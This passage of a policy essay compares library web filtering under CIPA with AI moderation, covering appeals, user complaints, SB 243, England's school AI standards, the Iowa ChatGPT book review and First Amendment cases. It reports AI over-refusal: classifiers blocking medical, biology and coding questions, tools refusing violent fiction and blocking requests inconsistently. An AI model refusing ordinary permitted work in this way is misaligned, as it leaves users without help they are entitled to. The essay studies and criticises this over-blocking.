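These figures are hard to interpret because the software retested each address only about every 45 days. If a provider fixed an error the day after the first test, the recorded delay would still be about 45 days. Vodafone's peak is better evidence of slowness, because a site that took 150 days to load again was probably still blocked at the previous test, around day 105. The study also counted every unblocking, including sites that had changed their content, so we can't tell how long providers took to correct an error after someone reported it. Errors that no one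 ever fixed don't appear in the figures.

### Did library patrons ask?

In the libraries the government chose as examples for the CIPA trial, staff sometimes took between 24 hours and a week to decide whether to unblock a page. Many libraries limited patrons to half an hour or an hour online per day. The court noted that a patron could spend more time requesting a page and checking whether it had been unblocked than reading it.

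Few patrons asked about blocked sites. The library in Fulton County received about six requests a year. Westerville had received fewer than ten since 1999, although Finnell found 27 wrongly blocked sites in three days of its logs. Greenville had received 28 since August 2000, or about one every three weeks, and Finnell's first count there was 154 wrongly blocked sites in two weeks. If those two weeks were typical, Greenville patrons questioned roughly one in 200 wrong blocks.

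The court attributed the low numbers to embarrassment and a wish for privacy. Emmalyn Rood, who at 13 had used a library computer to read about her sexual identity, testified that she would not have asked a librarian to turn off a filter. Mark Brown, who had researched breast surgery for his mother when she had cancer, said the same. Both had used unfiltered computers, so neither had needed to ask, but their accounts are believable. Houghton-Jan adds that a request may pass through several library employees, and sometimes the vendor's staff, before anyone unblocks the page.

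Embarrassment is probably only part of the reason some patrons don't ask librarians to unblock a page. A patron looking for a fly-fishing guide has no reason to be embarrassed, but can open the next search result faster than a librarian can answer. Others may not have known they could ask. Camdenton's schools answered requests within a day and received about 2,000 of them, so people do ask when they need a page and expect a quick reply.

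Tacoma's library dealt with both problems better than most. Its block screen let patrons email a request without giving a name, and David Biek, the librarian who had tested the filter, periodically read the logs and unblocked pages nobody had asked about. Anonymous requests could still take several days, and the library kept records that could have identified the senders, though Biek said it did not use them that way. In two cases where the logs appeared to show attempts to reach child pornography, Biek told the police, and the library handed over logs under a subpoena.

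Given these numbers, judging a filter or classifier by its complaints can be misleading. A company that received one report for every 200 wrong blocks could easily conclude that its classifier rarely made mistakes.

### What AI companies offered in writing

For *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues at the University of Chicago read the moderation policies of 14 US-based AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. They collected the policies between September and December 2024 and found the rules spread across 44 web pages.

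| What the policies included | Tools (of 14) |
|---|---|
| A ban on getting around the system's restrictions | 14 |
| A statement that users are responsible for what they enter and generate | 12 |
| A general way to report harmful output | 5 |
| An appeal that doesn't involve legal action | 5 |
| A way to give feedback on a questionable block | 3 |

Most of the appeals were for users whose accounts the company had restricted, not users whose prompts or answers it had blocked. DreamStudio, an image generator, offered no appeal when it blurred a picture by mistake, and told users they could "always try again with a different prompt".

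This advice has some merit. A web filter's error lasted until someone corrected the list, and the correction helped every later reader. A chatbot user typically wants one answer now, so rewording the question is more useful than winning an appeal next week. But all 14 tools prohibit users from getting around their restrictions, and the policies don't always make clear when rewording counts as doing so. Users who worry about losing their accounts may therefore avoid it.

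Account restrictions need a proper appeal because a user can't undo one by rewording a request. A suspended user also loses access to every harmless answer.

### What users said was blocked

Gao and colleagues also studied what users said on Reddit about moderation. They searched forums devoted to six AI tools for words such as "censor", "ban" and "refuse" and found 5,185 posts. After discarding irrelevant ones, they analyzed a random sample of the remaining 1,123 posts and their 33,465 comments.

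According to the University of Chicago's summary of the results, users generally found the tools good at blocking plainly malicious material, such as scams. But fiction writers complained that the tools would not write violent scenes in historical or fantasy stories, and artists ran into blocks over words with more than one meaning, which are the same kinds of mistakes that keyword filters made.

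Users also reported that a tool could block a request and then allow an identical one, or treat the same request differently in different accounts. Web filters rarely caused this confusion, since two patrons of the same library normally got the same result. The inconsistency makes retrying worthwhile, but users can learn little about the rule from one block. Explanations were often generic, and appeals could be very slow. One user was so worried about "triggering arbitrary warnings" that they had stopped using the tool. An AI company's count of blocks would not include people who gave up like this, just as the librarians' logs could not have included patrons who did the same.

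The posts can't show how common this is, because people write about moderation mostly when it annoys them and the search terms favored complaints. The researchers also limited the examples to creative work, such as stories and pictures, so the study doesn't cover scientists or programmers. The best evidence on professional work is still the Fable 5 case, in which Anthropic's classifiers blocked medical and biology questions and interrupted ordinary coding.

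### Five remedies and their costs

AI companies have since added remedies that few filter vendors or libraries offered. Each one deals with a different failure:

| Remedy | Failure of filters it addresses | Delay for the user | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible notice | Unexplained blocks | None | None |
| Answer from a substitute model | Days of waiting for a page | Very little | None beyond the original request |
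| Verified access | One setting for experts and everyone else | Until staff approve the user | Identity, employer and security practices |
| Settings that developers can adjust | Categories that were too broad | None once the developer acts | None |
| Published error rates | No official count of mistakes | No help with the current block | Staff may read samples of conversations |

Notifying users of a block matters more for AI than it did for web filters, because users could easily see that a web page was blocked but may not realize that a chatbot has given them a worse answer. Fable 5 at first gave some AI researchers worse answers without their realizing it. A notice is most useful if it identifies the subject that triggered the block and whether the cause was the question or an attached file. More detail could help an attacker.

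**Substitute models.** Library unblocking was so ineffective because users had to ask someone or come back later. Fable 5 avoids this by switching to an older model. For most questions, this is the best of the five remedies, but it helps experts least because they may need the stronger model.

In the trial libraries, staff usually judged unblocking requests by whether the page was suitable for minors, even when an adult had made the request. Verified access lets an AI company treat a virologist differently from an anonymous user. Anthropic already does this for some users whose organizations it has checked and for vetted life scientists.

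Applicants for verified access give up far more privacy than adult library patrons, who were not supposed to have to explain why they wanted the filter off. A scientist has to show who they are and where they work. This seems reasonable for research that could help someone make a weapon, but it would be much harder to justify for fiction or sex education, where people have the same reasons for privacy as Rood and Brown. Verification can also exclude people with good reasons for access but no institutional affiliation, such as independent security researchers.

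A developer who runs a classifier such as HaloGuard 1.0 can filter one category strictly and another leniently. A medical app could allow frank questions about sex that a children's app would block. The app's users can't change these settings, and developers may have the same incentive as schools to block too much.

The FCC never required schools and libraries to report their filters' errors. AI companies can choose to publish theirs, but they would need to report how many of the requests they blocked were harmless. Gao and colleagues mention that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images related to US political campaigns before the 2024 election. That count doesn't separate harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic's figure of 0.05 percent of queries flagged doesn't either, though it does give flagged queries as a share of the total.

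None of these remedies finds the errors that users never report. To find those, a company would have to regularly review a sample of blocks, as Biek did in Tacoma. It could then correct the classifier's rules and training examples, which would help everyone with a similar question. But employees would read some conversations whose authors had done nothing wrong, including people who, like Rood, wanted nobody to know what they had asked. Removing names from the sample would reduce this loss of privacy but not eliminate it, because people often identify themselves in what they write.

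## What should be expected where AI moderation is required by law?

Most of the moderation described so far was voluntary, and AI companies can loosen it if it annoys their customers. By late 2026, the law required some of it. The experience with CIPA suggests that companies and schools will block more than such laws demand, especially where they can be penalized for letting a prohibited answer through but not for blocking a harmless one. For AI, statutes and school decisions already provide part of the evidence for this, and the rest is inference.

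### What the rules require

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets standards for companies that supply AI products to schools and colleges. A product for students should "effectively and reliably" keep them from "harmful or inappropriate content". Its filtering should work throughout a conversation, in several languages and despite misspellings, and should account for context and the student's age. When the product blocks something, it should tell the student why. It should also log prompts and answers, and alert staff when a student tries to reach harmful content.

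The standards set no penalties and no limit on either kind of error. SWGfL, an online-safety charity, described the 2025 version as non-statutory. Suppliers need a complaints procedure, but only for "safety issues", which may not cover a blocked history question.

Under these standards, a wrong flag can lead to a report about the student as well as a blocked answer. Products should monitor for signs of distress, including references to depression and spikes in use at night, and may respond by alerting the school's safeguarding lead. A student who stays up late writing an essay about a depressed character could trigger such an alert, as a crossword clue triggered GoGuardian's suicide-risk classifier.

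English schools also have statutory guidance on filtering. As quoted in *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026), it tells schools to review their filters' effectiveness regularly and to be careful that "over blocking" does not lead to unreasonable restrictions. The quoted passage sets no error rate.

California's SB 243 became law on October 13, 2025, according to *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. It covers companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship, and exempts customer-service bots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says it is unclear which general-purpose chatbots count as companion chatbots. Operators must maintain a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is under 18, it must also take reasonable measures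 to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or urging the user to engage in sexual conduct.

California's *SB 243 Companion chatbots* lets anyone injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A user has no such claim when a chatbot blocks a harmless answer, because blocking too much doesn't violate the act.

The rules on AI compare with CIPA as follows:

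| Rule | Who must act | What they must keep out | Penalty | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Education standards | Suppliers of AI to schools and colleges in England | "Harmful or inappropriate" content | None | No limit or count, but students should get a reason |
| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots in California | Self-harm content; for known minors, also some sexual content | Lawsuits for at least $1,000 per violation | No limit or count |
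| CIPA | US schools and libraries that take certain federal money | Three kinds of pictures | Repayment of discounts | No limit or count |

The FCC has not extended CIPA to chatbots' written answers. In its 2026 notice, it asks whether students, parents and staff should have a way to report inappropriate content, but not whether they should have a way to report harmless content that a filter has blocked.

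Congress was still divided over children's online safety in August 2026. The House had passed a package of measures on June 29 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). On August 5, a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots; several senators had called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). A main disagreement was whether social media companies should have a "duty of care" toward young users (Roll Call, *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide*, 2026).

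Senators had also introduced narrower bills on chatbots. One, from Andy Kim and Jon Husted, would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Another, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would create a federal framework for chatbot providers, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

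A federal law could also override state rules such as SB 243, depending on its wording. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration was offering Congress online safety laws in exchange for blocking state AI laws.

### An Iowa district asks ChatGPT about its library

The school district in Mason City, Iowa, is the clearest example of an institution using AI to obey a content law. A 2023 state law, Senate File 496, barred school libraries from holding books with any description or visual depiction of a sex act. *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023) reported that the district's assistant superintendent, Bridgette Exman, gave ChatGPT the titles of about 50 commonly banned books and asked whether each contained such a description. The district then removed 19 books, including *Beloved*, *The Handmaid's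 Tale* and *Friday Night Lights*.

Just Security's *Using AI to Comply With Book Bans Makes Those Laws More Dangerous* reports that ChatGPT wrongly flagged three books, which Exman caught when she reviewed the results. If those three were in addition to the 19, at least 3 of 22 flags, or 14 percent, were wrong. But Pendharkar counted only 19 flags, so the two accounts don't quite match. When journalists repeated the question, they got different answers.

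The district's superintendent, Pat Hamilton, checked the 19 titles against a website where parents review books. Neither account mentions a similar check of the books ChatGPT cleared, so nobody knows how many it missed.

A better model would not necessarily have kept more books on the shelves. The Iowa law, unlike CIPA, made no exception for literary value, so removing *Beloved* was probably correct under it. A model that had read every page might have found more passages that the law prohibited.

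The penalties also gave the district a reason to remove books. A first violation brought a written warning, and a knowing violation could lead to disciplinary action against the superintendent or an employee. Removing too many books brought no penalty. Enforcement would not begin until January 2024, but the district removed the books before the school year started in August. Hamilton said that the state had given no guidance and that he wanted teachers to feel protected.

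The district already had a committee to review challenged books, but nobody had challenged these. In a statement to The Gazette, Exman said it was "simply not feasible to read every book" and called the use of AI part of a "defensible process". ChatGPT made errors, but it also gave the district a quick way to comply with a law that it lacked the staff to apply book by book.

This case involved one district using a 2023 chatbot, and the people who chose the 50 titles had already narrowed the search to books that others had banned. It is good evidence of how officials respond to a one-sided penalty, but not of how accurately current models classify books.

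### Will AI companies block too much for the same reasons?

Schools came to block far more than CIPA required in four steps. Congress imposed a narrow duty and penalized only failures to filter. Schools then chose strict settings to be safe, and vendors competed on how much they blocked. Some of these steps have clear parallels in AI moderation, but the parallels for others are still guesses.

SB 243 imposes a fairly narrow duty, but lawmakers have already proposed wider ones. One bill, analyzed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would strengthen the act's restrictions on sexually explicit material. Another, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would cover severe psychological or emotional harm that is "reasonably foreseeable" to "a reasonable child". Training a classifier to recognize explicit sex is easier than training one to predict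 emotional harm, so a company under the second rule would have more reason to block doubtful answers. England's duty is already broad, since the standards leave "inappropriate" largely undefined.

The one-sided penalty is in the text of SB 243. Lawyers at ZwillGen note that damages could add up over repeated interactions because the act counts each violation. The blocking rule from the filter studies shows what this could do to a company's threshold. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a company 1 cent in lost business, and one in 1,000 missed answers leads to a $1,000 award. A miss then costs $1 on average, so the cheapest threshold is:

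0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 1) ≈ 1 percent

The company would save money by refusing an answer that was 98 percent likely to be harmless. These amounts are illustrative, and the real incentive may be weaker. SB 243 requires a protocol, so missing a single harmful answer doesn't automatically violate it.

There is less evidence on what buyers choose. Denver's school district blocked ChatGPT on its devices and Wi-Fi, according to Westword's *Denver Schools Block Student ChatGPT Access*. A block is the strictest setting possible, but the district's stated reasons were ChatGPT's group chats and planned adult content, not a legal penalty. Officials in Mason City were cautious because of a penalty, but they were removing books, not configuring an AI product. No survey like the one the Kaiser researchers conducted by telephone shows which settings schools choose for AI.

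Suppliers advertise their compliance. Urquhart's *How our AI tools exceed the DfE’s latest safety standards* promotes the lesson-planning tools of Oak National Academy, a public body that provides teaching materials. GAT Labs, which sells monitoring software for school Chromebooks, mentions generative AI and deepfakes in a guide to CIPA and tells schools that compliance "means going beyond simple web filtering". Such marketing could persuade a school that the law requires more than it does. It doesn't show that products that block more sell better, so the claim that AI vendors compete on blocking is still an inference.

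Predictions based on web filters could fail when the buyer is also the user. A school buys a web filter, but students are affected by its mistakes. Someone who pays for a chatbot usually uses it too, and can switch to a competitor after too many refusals. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier two months after launch, though no law required it to. The filter record is therefore a better guide to AI products that schools buy for students than to chatbots that adults buy for themselves.

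### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

In the filter cases, courts assumed that the blocked material was speech, because people had written the websites. A court has questioned whether a chatbot's answers are speech.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her teenage son, Sewell Setzer. According to her complaint, as summarized by Brittain (2025) for Reuters, he took his life moments after telling a chatbot imitating a *Game of Thrones* character that he would "come home right now". The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. They compared it to the lines of video game characters (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025).

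On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in central Florida let most of the case proceed. She wrote that the companies had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of system behind these chatbots) are speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE, quotes her as "not prepared to hold" that such output is speech. Her ruling left the question open for later in the case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning, and other judges don't have to follow it.

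Garcia argued that speech requires a person who intends to express something. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes one precedent she cited, in which judges declined to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of a talking cat named Blackie because he was not a person.

The cat is a weak comparison because a chatbot's developers choose its training and instructions, and because its users have their own right to receive information, like the library patrons in the CIPA case. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* includes a warning that if chatbot output were not protected, a government could allow chatbots to recognize only two genders. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) similarly argues that the government would then have almost limitless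 power over what AI systems may tell people.

How much classifier errors matter in court would depend on whether the First Amendment protects AI output. If output is not speech and users have no right to receive it, a moderation law needs only a rational basis, and even a very high false-positive rate would probably not defeat it. If output is protected, a law that restricts it because of its content would usually face strict scrutiny. Evidence of wrongful blocking could then damage the government's case as much as it did in the CIPA trial court.

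The legal position also depends on how the government imposes the duty. Congress could make filtered AI a condition of school subsidies, as it did with web filters, and the 2003 decision upholding CIPA would be a strong precedent. That decision gives much less support to SB 243, which orders private companies to act and requires a self-harm protocol that covers adults as well as children. A public school that chooses a filtered chatbot for its students is in a much safer legal position, unless the product favors one viewpoint, as Camdenton's filter did.

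### What *Paxton* changed

In June 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court made it easier for states to defend laws that keep sexual material from minors. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, it voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires commercial websites to check that visitors are at least 18 if more than a third of the site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. A site that knowingly breaks the law faces penalties of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors see the material as a result.

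Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that states' power to keep minors from material that is obscene for them includes the power to ask for proof of age. He called the burden on adults incidental, because they can still see the material after proving their age, and applied intermediate scrutiny. Under this standard, a law must advance an important interest without burdening "substantially more speech than necessary", but it need not be the least restrictive option.

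The ruling weakens the argument that defeated the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), which was that filters on children's devices are a less restrictive alternative. The trial judge in Texas made the same argument, but under intermediate scrutiny it was no longer enough to block the law. Thomas distinguished the earlier cases as involving laws that banned the material for adults too. That description is hard to apply to COPA, which, like the Texas law, let publishers show the material to adults after an age check.

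According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law deserved strict scrutiny because it burdened adults' access to protected speech based on its content. FIRE's *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* criticizes the majority for creating a category of "partially protected speech".

The decision could support age checks for a chatbot that produces pornography. The Texas definition includes material that "describes" sexual acts, so it could cover text, which CIPA does not cover. A general-purpose chatbot would almost certainly fall below the one-third limit, but a state could set a different limit for chatbots.

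*Paxton* offers much less support for rules on self-harm, violence or emotional dependence, because these subjects are not obscene for minors. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a law against selling violent video games to minors, and that precedent would be a serious obstacle to such rules if chatbot output is speech. *Paxton* also repeated that states may not prevent adults from seeing material that is obscene only for minors. A law that led companies to give everyone the children's version would therefore be hard to defend.

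### The case for requiring moderation

The strongest reason for a mandate is that some children may already have died because of what chatbots told them or failed to tell them. Besides Setzer's case, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Juliana, a Colorado girl who started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. These cases don't show how often chatbots contribute to suicide, or whether a classifier would have prevented either death. But a companion chatbot can respond to a distressed child for months, which no web page could do, so failing to catch a harmful reply may be far more serious than failing to block the pages CIPA was meant to keep from children.

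Companies may not protect children well enough without a law. McQue found that technology companies were helping to write state safety rules while trying to exempt some of their key products. They may have had good reasons for some exemptions, but companies that already planned to meet the rules would have had little need for them. A company that makes more money when people keep talking also has a reason not to interrupt a harmful conversation.

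The technology has also improved since 2000, and a chatbot can respond to a warning sign without blocking anything. SB 243 relies partly on notices that refer users to crisis services, and showing one by mistake does much less harm than blocking a response by mistake.

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 messages show suicidal thoughts, and that a classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 1 percent of the other 99,900. It would flag 1,089 messages, of which 999, or 92 percent, would be flagged unnecessarily. A product that ended the conversation at every flag would be a poor one, but if each flag only adds a notice with a helpline number, most people would probably accept 11 unnecessary notices for each useful one.

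*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues against content restrictions, age verification and bans, partly because they could cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. The crisis notice in SB 243 is such a safeguard, so her argument works better against broad mandates than against every part of that law. Parental controls have critics too. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) objects to a federal bill for imposing a single approach on all parents.

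### Which designs would limit wrong blocks?

A narrow definition helps, but CIPA shows that it isn't enough. Official guidance can fail too. Most schools blocked social networks even though the FCC had said they didn't have to. Iowa's officials gave districts even less help. A regulator that wants to prevent overblocking should publish examples of what companies may allow, but shouldn't expect the examples alone to change what companies do.

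Separate rules for adults would fit both the 2003 CIPA decision and *Paxton*, but operators would need to know who is an adult. SB 243's extra duties apply only when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, so an operator might avoid finding out. It might instead estimate ages from how people write. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and software identifies 95 of them but mistakes 10 percent of the 900 adults for minors. The children's version would then go to 95 minors and 90 adults. Those adults would need a quick way to correct the mistake, probably by showing identification, and some would rather lose an answer than give up their privacy.

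The filter record gives better support for counting both false alarms and misses, because CIPA left the counting to people with a stake in the result. According to the National Law Review, SB 243 will require annual reports from July 1, 2027, that include the number of crisis notices. In the example above, an operator would report 1,089 notices, but nobody could tell from that number that 999 were unnecessary or that the classifier had missed 10 people who needed one.

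To find this out, someone would have to review samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, with protections for users' privacy. English suppliers are already supposed to log prompts and answers, so they would have most of the data. The regulator should specify the rule and the denominator. It should also use new test questions each time, so that vendors can't just correct their errors on a public test, as N2H2 seems to have done.

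A regulator could also penalize companies for wrong refusals. In the earlier example, a 25-cent penalty for each wrong refusal would raise the company's best threshold from about 1 percent to 21 percent (0.26 ÷ 1.26). Charging for individual refusals would be impractical because most users never report them, but a regulator could fine a company whose false-positive rate in an audit exceeded a published limit. The limit would have to vary by subject and be much lower for contraception than for nerve agents.
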